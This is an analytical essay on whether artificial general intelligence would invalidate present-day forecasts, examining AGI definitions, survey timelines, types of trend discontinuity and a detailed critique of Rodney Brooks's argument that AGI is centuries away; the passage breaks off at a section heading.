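# Artificial general intelligence as a break from existing trends, and what it would do to present-day forecasts

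## What would it mean for AGI to break existing trends?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, or whole human organisations, across nearly all of that work. Some writers think that by the time AGI exists, or soon afterwards, the world will differ so much from ours that today's forecasts will no longer apply.

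Predictions of such a break date back to at least the 1950s. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about a point in technological progress past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularised the name "singularity" for a point past which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people today to foresee. Von Neumann's prediction is about the end of a way of life, Good's is about the rate of progress, and Vinge's is about the limits of foresight, so any of them could come true without the others.

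### What counts as AGI, and when it would arrive

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system roughly at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It sets a far higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must work perhaps ten times faster than they do. A prediction about a world with superintelligence therefore might not hold in the first year of AGI.

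The choice of definition can move the expected date by decades. The clearest example is the survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run repeatedly since 2016. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), the combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116. The newest round, from December 2024, put the two dates at 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

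The gap between the two dates is odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they think full automation also requires. But the survey question concerns only what machines people could build. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide. Some of it probably comes from the wording of the questions.

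Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. That is eight years later than the newest survey's date of 2042, even though this target is easier than "every task, better and more cheaply" because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034.

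By other definitions, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has also said that AGI exists. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he defined it as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang repeated the claim in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition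 or a test for these statements, and no test is generally accepted. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, objects that such claims redefine a term that originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

If AGI is defined loosely enough to include the first language models, then it arrived some years ago and the claim that it breaks trends is false, because demographers and economists went on forecasting much as before. Sarma and colleagues trace the term "transformative AI" to a definition by effect: AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI breaks trends by definition, so no evidence is needed to show that it does. The claim is worth testing only if "AGI" describes what a system can do without specifying its effects.

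The arrival of AGI can be dated in more than one way. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it begins to affect society measurably. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Alexander similarly uses "diffusion gap" for the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives even odds that this gap will last less than ten years.

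### What a forecast relies on

Every forecast relies on something staying the same. In trend extrapolation, which means forecasting that a measured quantity will keep changing as it has so far, that is usually a growth rate. For example, Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in AI hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would raise "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms, by a factor of 10 billion. If investment stopped growing after the fifth year, the total would be about a hundred times smaller, even if the other two trends continued.

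Other forecasts depend on a causal relation. A finance ministry that predicts income-tax receipts from economic output assumes that wages rise with output. If machines did most of the work, output could match the forecast while receipts fell far short. Researchers predict what larger AI models will be able to do from scaling laws, the measured relations between computing power and performance. Genewein and colleagues find these laws highly predictive over a limited range, and cite cases in which the simple versions break down.

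The set of actors is easier to overlook. Anyone who forecasts the next decade's tax law assumes that elected politicians will write it and that voters and lobbyists will pressure them in the usual ways. None of the forecast's numbers represents that assumption, so an analyst can check them all and still miss that it no longer holds.

Trends can also break downwards. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that investment and improvement in AI will continue on their present course. They note that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could end it. A forecast that AGI will arrive in the 2030s is also an extrapolation, so it could fail in the same way as the forecasts that AGI is supposed to upset.

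### Five meanings of "discontinuity"

Broadly, a discontinuity is a change that extrapolating the past trend would not have predicted. In the narrow sense, it is a sudden jump in level. Writers on AGI also use the word for at least four other things, and which forecasts go wrong depends on which kind of discontinuity occurs.

Suppose a quantity, such as an economy's output, stands at 100 and has long grown by 3% a year. A forecaster who extends the trend expects about 181 after 20 years. In one alternative, the quantity doubles overnight and then continues to grow at 3%. In another, its growth rate rises to 30% a year, with no initial jump. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers often treat a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as the mark of transformative AI, and a rise from 3% to 30% would meet that standard.

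| Years after the change | Forecast (3% a year) | One doubling, then 3% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 206 | 130 |
| 3 | 109 | 219 | 220 |
| 10 | 134 | 269 | 1,379 |
| 20 | 181 | 361 | about 19,000 |

After the jump, the original forecast of the level stays too low by a factor of two. Every later milestone arrives about 23 years earlier than forecast, because doubling takes about 23 years at 3% growth. The forecast of the growth rate is wrong only at the moment of the jump, so a forecaster who measures the new level and restarts from 200 will be right from then on.

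With the change in growth rate, the forecast of the level is exactly right on the first day, but the actual level is 26% above the forecast after one year, twice the forecast after three years, ten times after ten and about 105 times after 20. Updating the forecast to the new level does not help a forecaster who keeps the old growth rate, because the error immediately starts growing again. The two paths cross at about 220 in the third year, so someone who saw only that year's figure would also need the following year's growth to tell which of the two breaks had occurred.

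Growth could also be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the size of the quantity and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows at 3% a year, compounded continuously, with the rate doubling whenever the quantity doubles. It reaches 250 after 20 years, which a forecaster who assumed steady 3% growth might consider a moderately bad miss. It reaches 1,000 after 30 years and becomes infinite shortly after year 33, without ever making a sudden jump. The faster growth need not last. Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth well before the infinite point and bend the curve into an S. An economy could therefore accelerate for two decades and then settle back to 3%. By contrast, a lasting rise from 3% to 30% involves no further acceleration once growth reaches the new rate.

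AGI could also change who acts and decides, which a growth curve would not show. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates this from the danger that AI capabilities grow faster than society can keep up with. It also lists the dangers that humanity loses control over superhuman AI systems and that the checks on power within and between states and companies erode. Output could go on rising by 3% a year while a few officials, or the AI systems advising them, took over decisions that now belong to legislatures. The forecast of output would then be accurate, but forecasts of laws, wars and the distribution of income would be of very little use. Growth could also conceivably reach 30% a year under the same parliaments, courts and company boards.

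The fifth meaning, loss of predictability, concerns what forecasters know rather than the quantity they are forecasting. If everyone knew in advance that growth would rise to 30% on a certain date, the break from trend would be enormous but perfectly predictable. Hyperbolic growth would also be predictable, until frictions set in, for anyone who had the right equation. Predictability can also vanish without any break in the trend. If the evidence equally supported a boom, a slump and no change, and the trend then continued, nobody would have had good grounds to predict that it would.

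Fast growth makes prediction harder in practice. If a forecaster knows only that growth will be between 2.5% and 3.5% a year, they can still predict that 100 will grow to between 164 and 199 in 20 years. With the same proportional uncertainty around 30%, from 25% to 35%, the range is about 8,700 to about 40,000. Genewein and colleagues conclude that under exponential or hyperbolic growth the median prediction may be of little use for decisions. They also doubt that AGI would bring a single step change, and think it may instead bring a series of transformative changes across science and technology. A series is harder to forecast than one jump, because each new baseline may soon be out of date.

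### Failure through distance and failure through cause

There are two different arguments that today's forecasts will not apply to a world with AGI. The first, made by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is that AGI is so distant that much else will change before it arrives. The second is that AGI itself will make the forecasts fail, however soon it comes. To tell which explanation fits a given forecast, we can imagine the year in question without AGI. AGI is the cause if the forecast would then have held, but if it would have failed anyway, the cause is how far off that year is.

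Alexander gives a small example of the second kind. He gives 25% and 50% estimates for the length of his diffusion gap, but discards the 75% estimate as irrelevant because by then other changes will have made the concept of diffusion obsolete. The gap begins only when AGI exists, so the changes he has in mind come after AGI and are presumably mostly caused by it.

An earlier expected date for AGI weakens the argument from distance. It doesn't change the strength of the argument from cause, but means that argument would apply sooner. If AGI arrives in 2098, 72 years of political, demographic and technological change will come first, as many years as separate 2026 from 1954, and few detailed forecasts would hold up over that period with or without AI. If it arrives in 2034, most of today's roads, laws and voters will still be around. Portfolio reports that the 50% date for machines better at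 every task fell from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the survey of late 2024, which shortened the wait from 45 years to 18.

The two arguments also need different evidence. The argument from distance depends on how badly long-range forecasts do in general, not on what AGI could achieve, so someone who expects AGI to matter about as much as the smartphone can accept it. The argument from cause needs evidence about the effects of AGI, and someone who expects AGI next year can accept it while rejecting the argument from distance.

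AI that falls short of AGI complicates the division. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can commission now, even if the best systems had stopped improving. By the test above, this counts as failure through distance, since it would make many forecasts for 2036 wrong even if AGI never came. But distance here means the amount of change before AGI, which might be large even within ten years.

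## What did Rodney Brooks claim, and does his argument hold?

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, and ran the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory from 1997 to 2007. In June 2017 he gave his plainest argument that human-level AI is far off, in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, a feature for which the magazine questioned ten technologists. The magazine asked when computers would be as capable as the brain. Brooks changed the question to when computers or robots would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and answered that this would take well over 100 years, maybe many hundreds.

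His other answers followed from that one. He wrote that nobody understands what the world will be like in 100 years, so nobody can sensibly project how human-level machines would change it. He asked readers to imagine opening Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which described a general-purpose computing machine before anyone had built one, and trying to project how computers would change the world over the next 70 or 80 years. When the magazine asked whether he had qualms about human-level machines, he said he had none at all and saw "no point in qualming", because the world would have changed so much by then.

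### The 2017 essay and the move to 2300

In an essay, Brooks (2017) described seven mistakes that people make when they predict the future of AI. He began with the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example was GPS. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. GPS now helps to synchronise the American electricity grid, a use its designers never considered. Brooks thought that people had overestimated AI's short-run effects in the 1960s, in the 1980s and again in 2017, and that they were most likely underestimating its long-run effects. He disputes how soon AI will have large effects, but still expects it to matter.

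He called another mistake "imagining magic". If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, Newton wouldn't know how it worked, so he wouldn't know its limits. He would not guess that it needs recharging, and he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people are in the same position with AGI. Because nobody knows how to build it or what its properties would be, people can credit it with whatever powers their argument needs. When the economist Russ Roberts (2018), in *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the people who expect such powers "could be right", Brooks replied that every technology so far has had limits. That answers the claim that AGI could do literally anything, but not the claim that its limits would be well above human ones.

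Brooks also attacked what he called "exponentialism". When he was raising research money at MIT, he used to show sponsors that an iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes of music in 2003, then 20, 40, 80 and, in 2007, 160. Ten more years of doubling would have brought that to about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the top iPod that year held 128. Growth had stopped because customers no longer wanted more storage once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection. Other exponential trends run into a physical limit, and some were never exponential. Brooks put AI in the last group. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took thirty years to succeed, nobody predicted its success, and no law determines how often such advances occur.

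The same essay also describes a trend that lasted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, used just four data points to predict how many components would fit on a microchip. He extended the trend by only ten years, but it lasted about fifty, although the doubling time lengthened. Anyone who extended the iPod trend would have been wrong, even though its five data points fit perfectly. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a trend will last. This counts against forecasts of early AGI that rely on such a fit, but it isn't evidence that AGI is centuries away.

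Under the heading "Hollywood scenarios", Brooks criticised people who imagine one new technology arriving in a world otherwise like today's. His example is *Blade Runner*, in which a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks wrote that "we will not suddenly be surprised" by superintelligence, because he expects that by the time anyone can build one, the world will already contain many lesser machine intelligences and people will have had long experience with them.

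The writer Martin Ford, who interviewed Brooks for the book *Architects of Intelligence*, asked him for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. Brooks said 2200, adding that it was just a guess. The average of the 18 forecasts Ford collected was 2099, and leaving Brooks out lowers it only to about 2093. In his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in talks. When a reader asked how he had worked out 2300, he replied that he had chosen it to illustrate the "absolute inanity" of predicting such dates.

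The 2019 post also contains a more careful version of his argument. Brooks wrote that *if* AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about its promises or threats, because people will have to completely re-engineer their world long before it arrives.

On any of these dates, everyone now alive will be dead when AGI arrives, and Brooks has said roughly that. He told IEEE Spectrum that human-level machines would not arrive in the lifetime of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects them by 2029, and that Kurzweil would die within a few decades "just like the rest of us". This remark is about individual lifespans and does not imply that humanity will have died out. Brooks seems to expect humanity to survive. *Best thing I read this week* (Meriwether-Hocker, 2025) summarises an interview in which he told the technology writer Om Malik that humans would do fine in a world full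 of robots and AI. In an essay quoted in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, Brooks wrote that today's humanoid robots, not humans, would be "long gone" within 15 years.

The deaths of people now alive don't strengthen the argument, since a forecast can come true after its author has died. The argument depends instead on how much the world changes in the meantime.

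### The steps of the argument

Written out as premises and conclusions, the argument of 2017 is:

1. Human-level machines are more than 100 years away.
2. Nobody today can say what the world will be like in 100 years.
3. Nobody can project a technology's effects without knowing the world it will enter.
4. So nobody today can sensibly project the effects of human-level machines.
5. Worrying about something is pointless when there are no facts about it and no understanding of it.
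6. So worrying now about human-level machines is pointless.

Brooks does not state the third step, but he needs it to get from the second to the fourth. It is too strong, because as the future gets more distant, detailed projections become hopeless well before rough ones do. The economist Robin Hanson, who answered the same questions for IEEE Spectrum, is nearly as pessimistic about dates as Brooks. He expected computers as capable as the brain within a century or so if people manage to copy brains into software, and in two to four centuries if not. He still projected that such computers would be cheaper than brains and would displace them in almost all jobs, and that the economy could grow much faster because factories can make computers quickly. Hanson may be wrong, but his reasoning only requires that the future still has jobs, factories and prices, and he can make it without knowing what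 people will wear or who will govern them.

The comparison with 1936 has a similar weakness. Turing's paper described a single machine that could carry out any computation given the right instructions. No reader could have foreseen social media or the smartphone from it, but a careful one might have made the vague but correct forecast that one kind of device could some day take over many kinds of calculation. Computers are also a large part of why the world of 2016 was so hard to picture from 1936. The example therefore supports the argument from cause, that a technology upsets forecasts through its own effects, at least as well as it shows the effect of 80 years of unrelated change.

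### If AGI comes soon

Nothing else in the list supports the conclusion without the first premise. If AGI arrived in 2034, the year by which Scott Alexander gives it a 50% chance, it would not be too far away for us to project its effects. Brooks's 2019 wording allows for this because it begins with "if".

His point about magic depends much less on the date. He told Ford that people discussing AGI today understand it about as well as Parisians understood the first hot-air balloons, when they worried that the height would suck out the passengers' souls. "We won't know what they will look like before they arrive", he said of such technologies. The Parisians could already see the balloons, so a technology can be near or present while the public is still badly wrong about it. Such ignorance should shrink as engineers settle on a design and test early versions. If AGI descended from existing systems,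 researchers would know something about it beforehand, and Newton's position would be a poor comparison.

The other reason to expect unpredictability is that AGI might itself change the world, an idea Brooks gives little credit. In his 2017 essay he described the singularity as the belief that AI will take off by itself and that "we have no idea what things will be like on the other side", and compared it to a religion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also appeared in the IEEE Spectrum feature, thought human-level AI within a small number of decades was credible, and said it would begin a new era that is hard to predict in much detail. He and Brooks agree that people today cannot describe the world after AGI, but disagree about when it will come, why it is hard to describe, and whether to worry. Someone who accepts Bostrom's dates instead of Brooks's can still conclude that the world after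 AGI is unpredictable, but has to defend that conclusion with Bostrom's reason.

### Unimaginable, but no surprise

Brooks holds that nobody today can imagine the world in which AGI will arrive, and also that superintelligence will not take people by surprise. These claims are compatible because the first is about people living now and the second is about people living when superintelligence arrives. Nobody in 1936 could have described a smartphone, yet the people who bought the first ones had already used mobile phones and computers for years. Similarly, the people of 2300 might find their machines ordinary even though nobody alive now can picture them.

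But "They will evolve technologically over time" is itself a forecast about how AI will develop during the same centuries that Brooks says nobody can foresee. His argument requires the intermediate machines to come first and to remain long enough for people to learn from them. In his account, quite annoying machines are followed by really grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, and then any that want to get rid of humans. He doesn't estimate how long each stage would last. If each took twenty years, people would have plenty of time to adjust, but if the whole series took three years, the last stage might well surprise them.

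Brooks's own remarks about deep learning make a slow series of stages less certain. He called its success an isolated event that nobody had predicted, and said other neglected lines of research might suddenly produce "a rapid step increase in performance". If AI progresses in unpredictable steps, one step could be large enough to skip several of the stages he describes. He can fairly reply that past technologies have usually given people time to get used to them, but that is an extrapolation from history, and if he relies on it, he has to accept extrapolation as evidence for other people's forecasts too.

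### Does ignorance justify having no qualms?

Ignorance alone can't justify calm, because if nobody knows anything about the effects of human-level machines, then nobody knows that they will be harmless. Hanson described the change as being as big as the move from foraging to farming or from farming to industry, and told IEEE Spectrum that anyone without qualms about a change of that size wasn't paying attention. The computer scientist Carver Mead was also calm, but for a different reason than Brooks. He said that people have always predicted that new technology would end society as they knew it, and that over the past 100 years the good has outweighed the bad by a large margin. That may not be enough to justify calm, but it is relevant evidence. Brooks can't use this evidence without giving up his claim that people can learn nothing useful from the past about a world with AGI.

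A reader of the 2017 essay objected that a similar argument could dismiss the threat of global warming, since human history contains no rapid change in global climate. Brooks answered that there has long been data on warming, while there is "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines are possible. He added that people can imagine any number of horrible futures and must at some point separate science fiction from reality, or fear will paralyse them. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to work on first. But he had written in the same essay that AGI is of course possible in principle, and that he would not have gone into AI if he had thought otherwise. He isn't contradicting himself, because human-level AI and superintelligence are different things. Still, someone who grants that machines could match people needs a reason to think they could not surpass them, and he gives none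 there.

His better defence is practical. He told Ford that people should worry about the risks they face now, such as insecure digital systems and the loss of privacy. Attention and money are limited, and effort spent in 2017 on a machine of the year 2300 would probably be wasted, just as nobody in 1736 could have done much about the safety of nuclear reactors. This argument also depends on AGI being as distant as he predicts. If AGI had a one-in-five chance of arriving within 20 years, ignoring it would make sense only if preparing now were useless or too expensive, and Brooks has not tried to show either.

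### How well does "well over 100 years" stand up?

Brooks is forecasting something slightly different from most other people. In his revised question of 2017, he asked about machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans. He told Ford that an AGI equivalent to a human would have to know that today is a different day from yesterday, and he counted the ability to handle physical objects among the main hurdles. A system with no body and no consciousness could be AGI as most forecasters now use the term and still fall short of what he had in mind. It could arrive in the 2030s, and his date for conscious robots could still be right. In that case, his date would no longer be a reason to think that such a system or its effects were far off.

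In 2019 Brooks argued that AGI cannot come before fully self-driving cars, because a human-level AGI should be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, had said that driverless cars would join ordinary traffic slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off, and probably much further. A reader of the post quoted another interview, in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years and then 30 to 50 years of phasing the cars in. Brooks replied that the early services would run only in limited areas, and that Urmson meant cars able to drive anywhere without help. Based on the reader's quotations, though, Urmson seems to have been estimating how long the cars would take to spread, and the first AGI could exist long before they filled the roads. Even if Brooks read him correctly, the argument puts the minimum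 at 2049 to 2069, more than 130 years before Brooks's earliest date of 2200.

Brooks published dated predictions and has scored them every year, which few forecasters do. On 1 January 2018 he predicted events in self-driving cars, in robotics and AI, and in human spaceflight, marking each as happening no earlier than a certain year, by a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. The predictions below are some of those that bear on AI, with his verdicts from his January 2026 scorecard (Brooks, 2026) and from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), written in mid-2026.

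| Prediction of January 2018 | Date given | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this, but remote staff help the cars |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, even if remote help is allowed |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
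| A conversational agent with long-term context | In the laboratory from 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, and really much further away |
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
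| A robot that understands its own and others' existence as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new technology takes several decades to reshape an economy. Most of his 2018 predictions likewise expected particular products to arrive slowly. In January 2026 he judged that those predictions had held up pretty well and had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. For machines that have to work in the physical world, the record supports him. In 2017 he collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars from executives. By the end of 2025, 18 of them had fallen due, and by his count none had come true.

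Brooks's record is weaker evidence about AGI because most of his predictions are only that something will not happen before a given year. Such a prediction counts as correct even if the event comes 50 years after that date or never happens. A forecaster who had written "not before 2100" beside every item would have scored very well. The record therefore shows that Brooks was right to expect delays, but it is little evidence of how long they will be.

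His scoring also leaves room for judgement. By January 2025 Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. He did not count it, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and because the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers do. Relying on remote staff is a significant limitation. During a power cut in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. But when he scored his prediction about 50 cities in mid-2026, he relaxed the definition to include services with remote operators. If he had applied that definition to the earlier prediction, he would have found it hard not to mark it as about eight years too pessimistic.

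Brooks was also generous to himself on the "next big thing". He had predicted something beyond deep learning, and he explains in the scorecard that language models are built on top of deep networks, with many more layers. He got the timing right but admits he had no idea it would be language models. He had claimed only to know how fast new ideas move.

The last weakness is that none of these predictions tests the premise. The most distant dated ones fall in the 2040s, and "not in my lifetime" would hold even if a robot with a six-year-old's understanding appeared in 2051. Every prediction in the table could therefore come true even if Brooks is wrong about AGI by a century.

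One of Brooks's remarks, from 2017, is closer to a testable claim. To show how far AI was from improving itself, he wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He called that "a long way" from AI that was better than people at writing AI. Less than nine years later, coding assistants would do better than such students on any exam a teacher might give them, such as saying what the program prints or finding the mistake in it.

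Brooks made the remark to show that self-improving AI was far off. That depends on whether a program can write and correct other programs, whatever one calls the ability. He might reply that the assistants do not really *understand* the code, since his 2017 essay lists "understand" among the verbs people apply too freely to machines and warns against inferring general competence from one good performance. But the assistants could lack understanding in his sense and still write and correct programs. He was right in 2017 that no program could do this, but wrong to treat the size of the gap as a guide to how long it would last.

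A similar point applies to the slow history of research that he often cites. He told Ford that a technology is not ready to become a practical product if it had not been demonstrated in a laboratory 30 years ago. Language models look like an exception to that rule, since the paper that introduced their key method appeared in June 2017 and the products were famous by 2023. In *Four Time Scales* he instead counts from the first mathematical models of neurons in 1943 and the version that became standard in 1960, and concludes that language models took sixty years. Either starting point is defensible. But if sixty years of work on language models had passed before most people noticed, then part of the wait for AGI may have passed too, and we can infer little from a slow history about how much is left.

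### Brooks's present view, and the best case for it

Language models have not changed his mind. In the scorecard of January 2026, Brooks explains that they learn which word is likely to come next, so their output sounds like an answer whether or not it is accurate. When he first used ChatGPT, for help adapting old software to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that did not exist. He credits coding assistants with real progress since then, but considers coding a narrow field. He expects further gains to come mainly from "boxing in" the models with software that checks and limits them, and thinks more training will not necessarily help. The models also lack a lasting memory of events, which he thinks a coherent agent would need. In *The Myth Buster*, a *Newsweek* interview, he worries that enthusiasm for language models is drawing researchers away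 from many other ideas that were close to producing good results.

Brooks's best argument for a long wait compares AI with flight. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, likens the AI of 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered aeroplanes possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel in ways the Wright brothers did not foresee, and Brooks expects AI to do as much. But he likens achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A century of improvements to aeroplanes would not get anyone there, because a rocket works on different principles, and nobody has yet invented AI's equivalent of the rocket. Nobody knows how deep AI's "gravity well" is either, meaning how hard the problem will be. Similarly, 200 years ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough to leave the Earth,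 and they might never have been if the Earth were four times as wide.

This is a better argument than the one from self-driving cars, because it gives a reason why rapid progress might not be progress towards AGI. It also answers the objection that Brooks is inconsistent when he calls dates inane but says "well over 100 years". Someone can know that current methods won't produce AGI without knowing when other methods will. If AGI does need an invention that nobody has made, the speed at which language models improve doesn't help predict when it will arrive, and experts surveyed about the date are guessing.

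The argument depends on that "if", and the analogy can't show whether it is true. Brooks acknowledges that he held the belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit. In 2020 he compared human-level AI to the Moon because existing systems seemed to be the wrong kind of machine to get there. Since then, machines of broadly the same kind have learned to hold conversations and write software. This might mean that human-level AI was nearer than he thought, or only that such machines can do more than he expected. It is also possible to share his doubts about current methods without accepting his dates. The psychologist Gary Marcus was just as sceptical of deep learning in 2017, when he told IEEE Spectrum that it was not strong enough for hard problems in language and common sense, but he still thought that machines might read and reason as fluently as people in 20 to 50 years. In *Six or seven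 predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027, a much easier claim to defend than ruling it out for a century.

Taken literally, the history of flight suggests an earlier date for human-level AI than any Brooks has given. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, 66 years later. If the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning corresponds to the first powered flight, the same interval would put human-level AI in 2078. There is no reason to expect AI to advance at the same pace as aviation. But an unknown distance could as easily be short as long, so the gravity well analogy supports great uncertainty about the date and does not favour 2300 over 2078 or 2040.

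A reader commented under the post that only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, while a lot of interesting technology lies between today's AI and human-level AI. Although this objection weakens the analogy, it supports the argument from distance, because AI short of AGI could upset forecasts on its own, much as aeroplanes changed warfare and commerce decades before anyone left the atmosphere.

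## Can people predict what minds smarter than theirs will do?

Brooks's argument depends on AGI being far away. An older argument for why prediction fails is that people cannot foresee the choices of a mind smarter than their own.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest remark usually cited for this view comes from Ulam's obituary *John von Neumann* (1958), and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. Ulam used the phrase "essential singularity" for the turning point that he and von Neumann had discussed. Just before this, he quoted von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. As Ulam reported him, von Neumann didn't claim that nobody could know what would follow.

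In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also wrote that human survival depended on building one early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good evidently thought people could forecast some things about life with machines smarter than they are.

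In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) concluded from the steady improvement of computer hardware that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to speed up once such intelligence drove it, and to include the creation of still more intelligent minds.

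Vinge then compared this change with the rise of humans. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such trials much faster still would be as big a break from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He concluded that "our models must be discarded" at that point. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now met "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

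Faster progress and a wide difference in ability don't by themselves make the future unpredictable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the argument's missing premise in a 2007 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Summarising Vinge's position, he wrote that to know what a superhuman intelligence would do, "you would have to be at least ...". His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level.

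On this premise, a machine at roughly the human level is no harder to predict than a person, so the argument applies to AGI only if something smarter soon follows. Vinge thought there was "little doubt" that it would. He also distinguished a mind that is faster than ours from one that is better. A human-like mind running a million times faster would get through a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, but a person with enough time could still follow each step. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight. Similarly, only a better mind could have insights that people would never reach, however much time they had.

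### Three claims under one name

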